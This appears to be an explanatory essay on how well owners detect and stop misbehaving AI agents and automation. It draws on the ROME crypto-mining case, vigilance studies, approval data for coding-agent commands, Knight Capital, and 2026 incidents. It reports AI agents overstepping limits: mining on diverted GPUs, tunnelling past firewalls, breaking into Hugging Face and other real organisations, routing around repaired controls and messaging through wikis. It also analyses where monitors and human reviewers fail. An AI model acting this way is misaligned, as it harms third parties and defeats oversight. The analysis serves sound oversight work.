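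The developers' technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an urgent meeting they held early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which watches network traffic for security problems, flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. The alerts were severe and of several kinds, including attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

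The first warning had not come from the team's training curves, which are graphs of training progress. This is not surprising if the curves mostly tracked scores, because an agent that completed its tasks and also mined cryptocurrency could score as well as one that only completed its tasks.

The developers at first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, suspecting misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its own system records and the agent's training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs for those episodes recorded the agent starting the actions that produced it.

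*Let It Flow* reports that the agent had used some of the team's graphics processors for mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks required neither. Using the processors for mining was diversion in Pinter's sense.

### How the timing pointed to the agent

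The team's first diagnosis was wrong but sensible. Security staff know that intruders often break into servers to mine cryptocurrency, and hardly anyone had seen an AI agent start doing it during training. But even if the team had put the chance that the agent was responsible at only 1%, matching the times of the alarms to the agent's training runs could have quickly raised that estimate under Bayes' rule.

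Assume that the suspect episodes took up 30% of the training time. If an intruder was responsible and unconnected with the agent, each alert would have had a 30% chance of falling within one of them by accident. If the agent was responsible, every alert would have done so. After n matching alerts, the odds that the agent was the cause are

(0.01 / 0.99) × (1 / 0.3)^n

Four matches bring the probability to about 55%, and ten bring the odds to roughly 1,700 to 1. These numbers are invented. The real evidence would have accumulated more slowly, because alerts in a burst are not independent, but a modest number of matches can still overcome a strong initial belief.

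The result depends heavily on the 30% figure for time spent using tools. Agents in training may use tools most of the time, and at 95%, ten matches would raise the probability only from 1% to about 1.7%. Matches also add little if the investigators cannot tell which of many agents was active, because when hundreds run at once, some agent is using a tool at every moment. The team's finding was useful because the traffic coincided with specific episodes. The logged commands were stronger evidence because they directly connected the agent to the traffic.

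None of this shows why the agent did it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) takes this to mean that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks. That is possible, but a log of commands doesn't prove it. The agent may have picked up the behaviour from examples in its training data, or strayed from its task in some other way. An outsider could also have produced this timing by planting an instruction in a file.

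### What the developers left out

The developers' account of the incident is about a page long and gives no figures. They do not report how long the activity lasted, how many runs it affected or how much of the processors' time went to mining. They say that the mining raised their operating costs, but not by how much. They also do not explain how the traffic got past their sandbox system, which was meant to restrict what each agent could reach on the network.

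It isn't entirely clear which model was responsible. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but they describe it in a part of the paper about preparing training data, and other, stronger models had produced some of that data. Press reports have generally assumed it was ROME.

Nobody outside the team seems to have confirmed the story. The Block reports that the paper appeared in December 2025 but attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when the head of another AI company posted the passage on X. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately replied to The Block or to Axios, which covered the incident in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The OECD's public database also has an entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, but an AI wrote it from press coverage, so it adds no new evidence.

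A follow-up post on X, attributed to Alibaba, gave a milder account. It described a model that was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have something suspicious to investigate. According to the post, safety monitoring caught this immediately and everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox. *Let It Flow*, by contrast, describes behaviour outside the intended sandbox, a wrong first diagnosis and recurring violations. The two accounts may describe different events. If they describe the same one, at least one is wrong about how well the monitoring worked.

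### Whether the case supports the objection

If the developers' account is right, the case is fairly good evidence that owners notice waste. An alarm went off while the agent was diverting valuable resources, and the people responsible traced the alarm to the agent during its training. Axios reports that they then tightened the agent's restrictions and improved its training.

The team also had two sets of records that many owners lack. The firewall was part of the cloud provider's security system, so its records did not depend on the agent's own logs. The team had kept those logs in enough detail to compare them with the firewall alerts minute by minute. The alerts alone would not have explained what happened, and without them the team would have had no reason to examine any of the thousands of ordinary-looking episodes in the logs.

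The firewall was there to catch intruders and misconfigured servers, and it caught the agent because the agent's traffic resembled theirs. If the agent had wasted the same processors on pointless calculations inside its sandbox, it would have produced no suspicious traffic. The owner would have had to notice the waste in the computing bill or in slower training, and could have missed a small amount for a long time. The case is therefore better evidence that security monitoring catches agents that produce suspicious traffic than that owners notice waste in general.

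The wrong diagnosis also matters, but how much depends on how the team responded. Blocking the outgoing connections would have stopped the mining whether an intruder or the agent was behind it, while changing staff passwords would have helped only against an intruder. But a team that blocked the traffic and closed the case would have gone on training an agent that ignored the limits of its task. The repeated alerts prevented that here. A single burst of alerts might not have given the team enough evidence to reject its first explanation.

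The delay seems to have done no lasting damage, although it is hard to be sure without knowing how long it lasted or what it cost. Some other agents have acted much faster than people could investigate. The case also cannot show how often owners notice such behaviour. The developers had a record of the episodes that set off the firewall, but to estimate a catch rate they would also need to know how many episodes involved unauthorised work that did not set it off. They could estimate this roughly by having someone read the logs of a random sample of unflagged episodes. If the reader found no unauthorised work in 300 of them, the rule of three would put its rate among unflagged episodes below about 1%, provided that the reader could recognise such work.

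## How well people watch a machine that usually works

Even with good meters and alarms, a person has to check the readings and decide whether something is wrong. At the mill, this might be an operator who used to run the furnace by hand and now sits at a screen while an AI controller runs it. The argument that people would notice a faulty AI depends on this operator paying attention and knowing what to do, but both become less likely the longer the controller works well.

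### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks that the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators raise a furnace from 700 to 720 degrees, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature moves smoothly. Beginners overshoot and correct too hard, so the temperature swings. An operator who has only watched for five years may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

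Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The first people to supervise an automatic plant had learned the work by doing it, but Bainbridge worried that their successors wouldn't have that experience. Catalini and colleagues have the same worry about the people who will check contracts and code.

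Watching the controller is harder than it sounds. The mill bought it because it makes better decisions than the operator, and it makes them faster and from more readings than a person could follow. The operator can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task".

A capable controller can hide a fault. If a furnace starts losing heat through a crack, the controller burns more gas and the temperature stays at 700 degrees. An operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing unusual until the burners reach their maximum and the temperature suddenly drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

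Some of this applies less to office work, where a manager reviewing an agent's draft contract can usually spend an hour on a doubtful clause. Friedrichsen accepts this difference in *AI and the ironies of automation*, but argues that firms buy agents for their speed and expect reviewers to keep up, which brings back much of the time pressure of a control room.

### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watching for rare signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half hour, or once in every 150 jumps on average, the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and they had to report it. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. A telephone call partway through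 restored it for a while.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The clock experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, since the volunteers still noticed most of the double jumps. But a double jump came every two and a half minutes on average, while the mill's operator might wait two years for a real fault.

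One traditional remedy is to make operators write down the readings every hour. Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Trust in a reliable machine

People also tend to check a usually reliable machine less than they should, which psychologists call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it by having 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed.

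The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at catching the automation's failures. But when participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

This suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. Someone with three tasks has good reason to neglect the one that a machine seems to be doing well. A 1989 report by Thackray and Touchstone for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, is compatible with this. Its results did not support their expectation that people monitoring simulated air traffic would become less alert and miss more conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped to detect them.

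An owner could therefore reduce complacency by paying someone to do nothing but watch the machine. But this is expensive, and it would not prevent the decline in attention that Mackworth measured in people who had no other task.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car and the operator did.

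The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the operator to intervene and had programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent a collision.

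The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the collision, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

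She had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. Nothing had gone wrong then, which could easily have made looking away seem safe.

Uber had also weakened its supervision of the operators. Five months earlier it had cut the crew from two operators to one, after giving them a tablet that made it easier to record notes. Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber gave this operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If her other trips were like this one, someone who checked ten random moments of her videos would have seen her looking down in about three.

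The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine runs, and that the word "complacency" wrongly attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind. It still seems fair to blame her for watching television against the company's rules. But the NTSB also concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and if each had a 1% chance of losing concentration on a given trip, the chance that all of them stayed attentive on one trip each would be about 8%.

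The car made an error rather than pursuing a goal its owner hadn't intended. But the operator's job would have been the same in either case, and it was probably easier here because a person on a lit road is much more obvious than a misdirected purchase order.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Experts who are actively using a system can also miss its decline. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that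 something was wrong.

The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The participants should have disagreed with the AI often. If a doctor is right 80% of the time without help, and the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, the doctor will disagree about 26% of the time with an AI that is 90% accurate, and 80% of the time with one that is always wrong. But a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken. The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although the accuracy of their unassisted judgements held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

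Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. This did not improve their overall accuracy, and on the last ten recordings they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A likely reason is that they had only the same recording to settle a disagreement with the AI.

Participants rejected some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have given them a score of zero at the end. But half of them answered once before seeing the AI's advice, and as the AI got worse, those first answers scored higher than the answers participants gave with its help. The experiment was short and artificial, and a real system might decline more slowly or unevenly. A hospital could also compare results across many doctors, which would give it a much better chance of noticing a decline than any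 one doctor would have.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company argues that many users click without reading, and in August 2026 it announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions by default.

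A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a separate test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

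The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic says testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and says that teams using the automatic mode ship about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and an engineer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. However, being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The classifier's 89% depends on which dangerous commands Anthropic chose.

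An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favourable figure for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes in the post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

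Few people seem to check every command. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that the same users don't simply approve everything, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, because plans come up less often than commands and give users more to disagree with. Friedrichsen is less optimistic about plans, because agents often write a hundred confident lines in which one serious error is easy to miss.

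### What a person adds to the classifier

A firm might keep both the classifier and the human, so that a dangerous command has to get past both. The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands in Anthropic's test and the testers missed 86.4%. If they failed independently, both would miss

0.110 × 0.864 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. Even then, adding a person would stop only 15 more commands out of every 1,000 dangerous ones.

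The actual improvement would have been smaller. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

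The testers and the classifier missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had made mistakes independently. They refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Both were judging much the same text, so some commands probably looked routine to both.

Those six extra catches would take a lot of work in practice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds reading each request. At the rate in the test, in every 175,000 requests, or about 240 hours of reading, the person would catch one dangerous command that the classifier had missed. That is not worthwhile for ordinary commands, but it might be if a single mistake could destroy a company's database.

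A careful project owner could probably add more than the paid testers did. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some code may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the request meant, which the user already knows. The testers had no projects of their own in the test, so they had much less of this knowledge.

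### Poor eyesight or too much trust

A reviewer can miss dangerous commands for two reasons. Dangerous and harmless commands may look alike, or the reviewer may see a difference but approve anything that isn't blatantly dangerous. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two conditions apart and how cautiously they respond (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people looking for an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

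In the simplest version, each command gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions vary, but dangerous commands look more suspicious on average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. The reviewer also has a threshold, and refuses any command that looks more suspicious than that. If H is the share of dangerous commands refused and F is the share of harmless ones refused, then

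d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve.

Anthropic's figures give a rough illustration. Take H as the testers' 13.6% and F as the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse. These come from different groups of people, so the result is not a proper measurement. It gives

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

The table shows what would happen if this reviewer became more suspicious, or became better at telling the commands apart.

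| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.78, present threshold | 14% | 3% |
| Sensitivity 0.78, lower threshold | 50% | 22% |
| Sensitivity 2.5, present threshold | 73% | 3% |

Telling reviewers to be more careful mostly lowers their threshold for refusing a command. To catch half of the dangerous commands, this reviewer would have to refuse more than a fifth of the harmless ones, and few employers would tolerate that for long. Better information raises sensitivity, so the reviewer catches more without extra false alarms. For example, the request could show that a command will delete 4,000 files and that no backup exists.

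The fall from 17% to 5% during a session could have either of two causes. Tired reviewers may stop reading, which lowers their sensitivity, or they may learn that requests are nearly always harmless and raise their threshold for refusing. If sensitivity stayed at 0.78 and only the threshold changed, refusals of harmless commands would have fallen from about 4% to 0.8%. Anthropic does not report whether that happened, but an employer would need to know in order to fix the problem.

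When faults are rare, reviewers are partly right to require stronger evidence of danger before refusing a command, but they should also consider the possible damage. If refusing a harmless command costs $1 in lost time and approving a dangerous one costs $10,000, the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 10,000. Most people can't judge such small chances by intuition.

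Warnings may help people who trust a system too much. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which covers several experiments on a simulated medical task, participants adopted less of an AI's bias when the researchers warned them that it could make mistakes. They were not medical experts, however, and a warning can't supply information that the reviewer lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring depends on whether useful cues are available as well as on whether people can interpret them. A capable person can miss a cue if the screen is badly designed or there is too little time.

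### When people do catch faults

The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent a system's harmful outcomes. It often blames poor implementation or a lack of control over the system, problems that owners can address.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that suit the job. The operator in Tempe had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road, but her attention failed, and the company did little to support it.

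Giving reviewers fewer decisions helps. A firm could let software handle routine commands and ask a person only about those that delete data, spend large sums or change who has access. If this reduced 200 requests a day to four, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each. The firm would depend on its software to pick the right four, though, so it should also have someone read a random sample of the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

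Reviewers also need time to think. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, but are much less effective under time pressure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is indispensable, although designers often treat it as a weakness. Few of their procedures and automatic systems would work without it. An operator who hears an odd noise and walks over to the furnace may find a fault that no alarm covers.

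That operator also has information that did not come from the controller. The doctors who formed their own opinion first had no such source, such as a confirmed diagnosis from another test, to show them whether they or the AI had been wrong. In the paperclip factory, a reviewer who bends 50 clips can catch a fault that does not appear on the production screen.

Practice in handling faults is hard to arrange because real faults are rare. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Making the real controller fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it.

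Anthropic's test suggests another form of practice for people who approve an agent's commands. A firm could occasionally show its reviewers a fake dangerous request, block it whatever they decide, and tell them afterwards that it was a test. Reviewers would see dangerous requests more often, and the firm would learn how many they catch. If a reviewer refused 40 out of 50 fakes, their true catch rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. But the fakes would have to resemble real faults, or reviewers would only learn to spot fakes.

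All of this costs money. If the mill's operators ran the furnace by hand for one hour in every 40, the mill would give up about a fortieth of whatever the controller saves. An owner may find that hard to justify for a controller that hasn't failed in years. Yet Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

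## Whether the response comes before the damage

An operator who spots a fault and knows what to do about it can still be too late. Every step of the detection chain takes time, and oversight prevents the damage only if

recording + flagging + recognising + stopping < time to harm

The four delays on the left add up to the response time, which runs from the start of the fault until somebody stops it. The time to harm runs from the start of the fault to irreversible damage.

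Suppose the paperclip factory's purchasing agent starts ordering steel that nobody asked for. The log records the first order within a minute, and a program that scans the log every 15 minutes flags it 14 minutes later. A clerk spends 35 minutes working out that the orders come from the agent and not from a colleague, then another ten finding someone who can cancel the agent's password, which brings the whole response to an hour.

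Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the damage grows. If the damage doubles every D minutes, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) over a response time of R minutes.

| Damage doubles every | Growth in one hour | Growth in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| Hour | 2-fold | 41% |
| Day | 3% | 1.5% |

A clerk who finished 20 minutes sooner would prevent three quarters of the damage in the first row but only about 1% of it in the last. When losses double quickly, being able to absorb larger ones gives a firm little extra time. A loss that starts at $1,000 and doubles every ten minutes reaches $1 million after about 100 minutes. A firm that could survive a loss of $10 million would have only 33 minutes more.

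Average response times can also mislead. Suppose a firm stops nine faults out of ten within half an hour but takes two hours over the tenth, because it starts at night. The average response time is 39 minutes, which would multiply damage that doubles every ten minutes by about 15. The average growth is actually

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4,096 ≈ 417

and nearly all of it comes from the one slow response. Real damage stops doubling at some point, when the agent runs out of money or the supplier runs out of steel, but a firm may not want to rely on that.

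### Sudden damage and slow damage

Some faults do all their harm so quickly that a faster response wouldn't help, as when an agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The firm has to block such a command before it runs or make the harm reversible. At PocketOS, a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the loss to some hours of work.

Slow faults leave people plenty of time to respond, but often nothing prompts them to start. The mill's controller took about 43 weeks to wear out the furnace lining and set off no alarm, so the response time depends on how often somebody inspects the lining. With a yearly inspection, a controller that started its short warm-ups just after one visit would destroy the furnace about nine weeks before the next. With a quarterly inspection, the engineer would find that 30% of the lining had gone in 13 weeks instead of the usual 5%, and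 the mill would still have 30 weeks to act.

A slow fault can become a fast one when a firm gives an AI agent more authority. An agent that overpays each supplier by 1% loses money gradually, but once it has authority to sign a five-year contract, it can commit the firm to five years of overpayment at once.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The brokerage Knight Capital nearly ruined itself one morning in 2012, although it had received warnings an hour and a half before it lost any money. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

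Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function used a count of the shares the router had already traded to determine when to stop. In 2005, programmers moved the code that kept this count, and nobody retested the function.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders that worked properly on seven servers would start the old function on the eighth.

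At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff emails that named the router and described an error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading, which is slightly above the often-quoted total of $440 million.

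When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit within a second. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

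Knight's technicians then looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of this change or the loss it caused. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the repair would have multiplied the faulty trading by eight, and five minutes of trading after it would have done as much damage as 40 minutes before it.

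The faulty trading ended about 134 minutes after the first email, and the fault cost nothing for the first 89 minutes because the market had not yet opened. Anyone who had read an email at 8:01 would have had time to check all eight servers. After the market opened, the people watching had to diagnose the fault and decide what to do while it cost $10 million a minute, and they had no written procedure for an incident. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

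Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly left test data in a trading system. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send out bad orders in the same way. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what SEC (2013) announced as the first case under its market access rule.

### From trading software to AI agents

Knight's router was ordinary software that malfunctioned, so its behaviour wasn't misdirected. But the people in charge would have faced much the same problem if it had been. Nobody read the record, the screen showed the symptom without the cause, and the router acted faster than people could think.

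The comparison fails in two respects, one of which makes AI agents easier to stop. Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 22 seconds. That average comes from the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). People have more time to catch such agents than Knight's staff had.

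The other difference is that an agent may look for another way to finish its task when engineers block the first, which makes it harder to stop. Knight's router couldn't work around a repair, and it repeated the same error until somebody disconnected it. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had been misusing to reach the internet. Within two days of the new version going live, agents had used it to reach the internet again.

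### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

That repair was one of several chances OpenAI had to prevent the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
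- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a test of hacking skills, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
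- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack by an unknown AI system. The next day OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this record that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn what its agents had done, or 23 days from the June alert and about eight weeks from late May.

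The warnings failed at different steps. In May, people saw the behaviour, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the incident in July. In June, two weeks before the break-in, a tool flagged the activity and people found the agents responsible, but nobody stopped them.

The June decision is easier to understand given that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so responders may well have expected some hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. But stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in unless OpenAI had also understood that its agents were communicating and had kept the later tests from starting.

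Even the final response left several hours for more damage. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned problem at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

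### How the damage at Hugging Face built up

The agents reached more sensitive things as the break-in went on, so there was no single moment when the harm occurred. OpenAI's timeline gives these intervals, measured from the first leak early on Saturday 11 July.

| Time since the first leak | What the agents had newly obtained |
|---|---|
| 0 | Confidential settings, including credentials |
| 11.5 hours | The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
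| 16 hours | A key to its internal network |
| 36 hours | Credentials for its production databases |
| 44 hours | Private source code |

A response within an hour would have come too late for the first row but in time for all the others, as long as it included replacing the leaked credentials. Even a response the following morning could have protected the databases and the source code. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers afterwards, but it couldn't undo the copying of the code.

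Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. An AI-assisted system for sorting security signals first revealed the attack. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Its investigators faced another delay when they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. A company that had never tested its tools on this kind of material might have lost more time.

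### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

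The transcripts of these tests had been available for months. At least 12 weeks passed, depending on the date in April, before anyone recognised what was in them, although recognising it took only a day once people looked. Random checks would probably not have helped, because only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

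In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, and the site's own security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, and the model had used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. In 122 runs of its hacking tests, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. UK AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

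That hour started at the discovery. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so the full response time may have been as long as three days. The institute knows of no harm. In one case an agent tried to get its code into a project maintained by a stranger, who looked at the code and rejected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

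OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026), OpenAI says its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that such incidents need more transparency.

In the table, a blank cell marks an unknown date or an unknown fact.

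| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | When the developer or tester knew | When those affected or the public heard | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July, after warnings from May | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI told it on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories |
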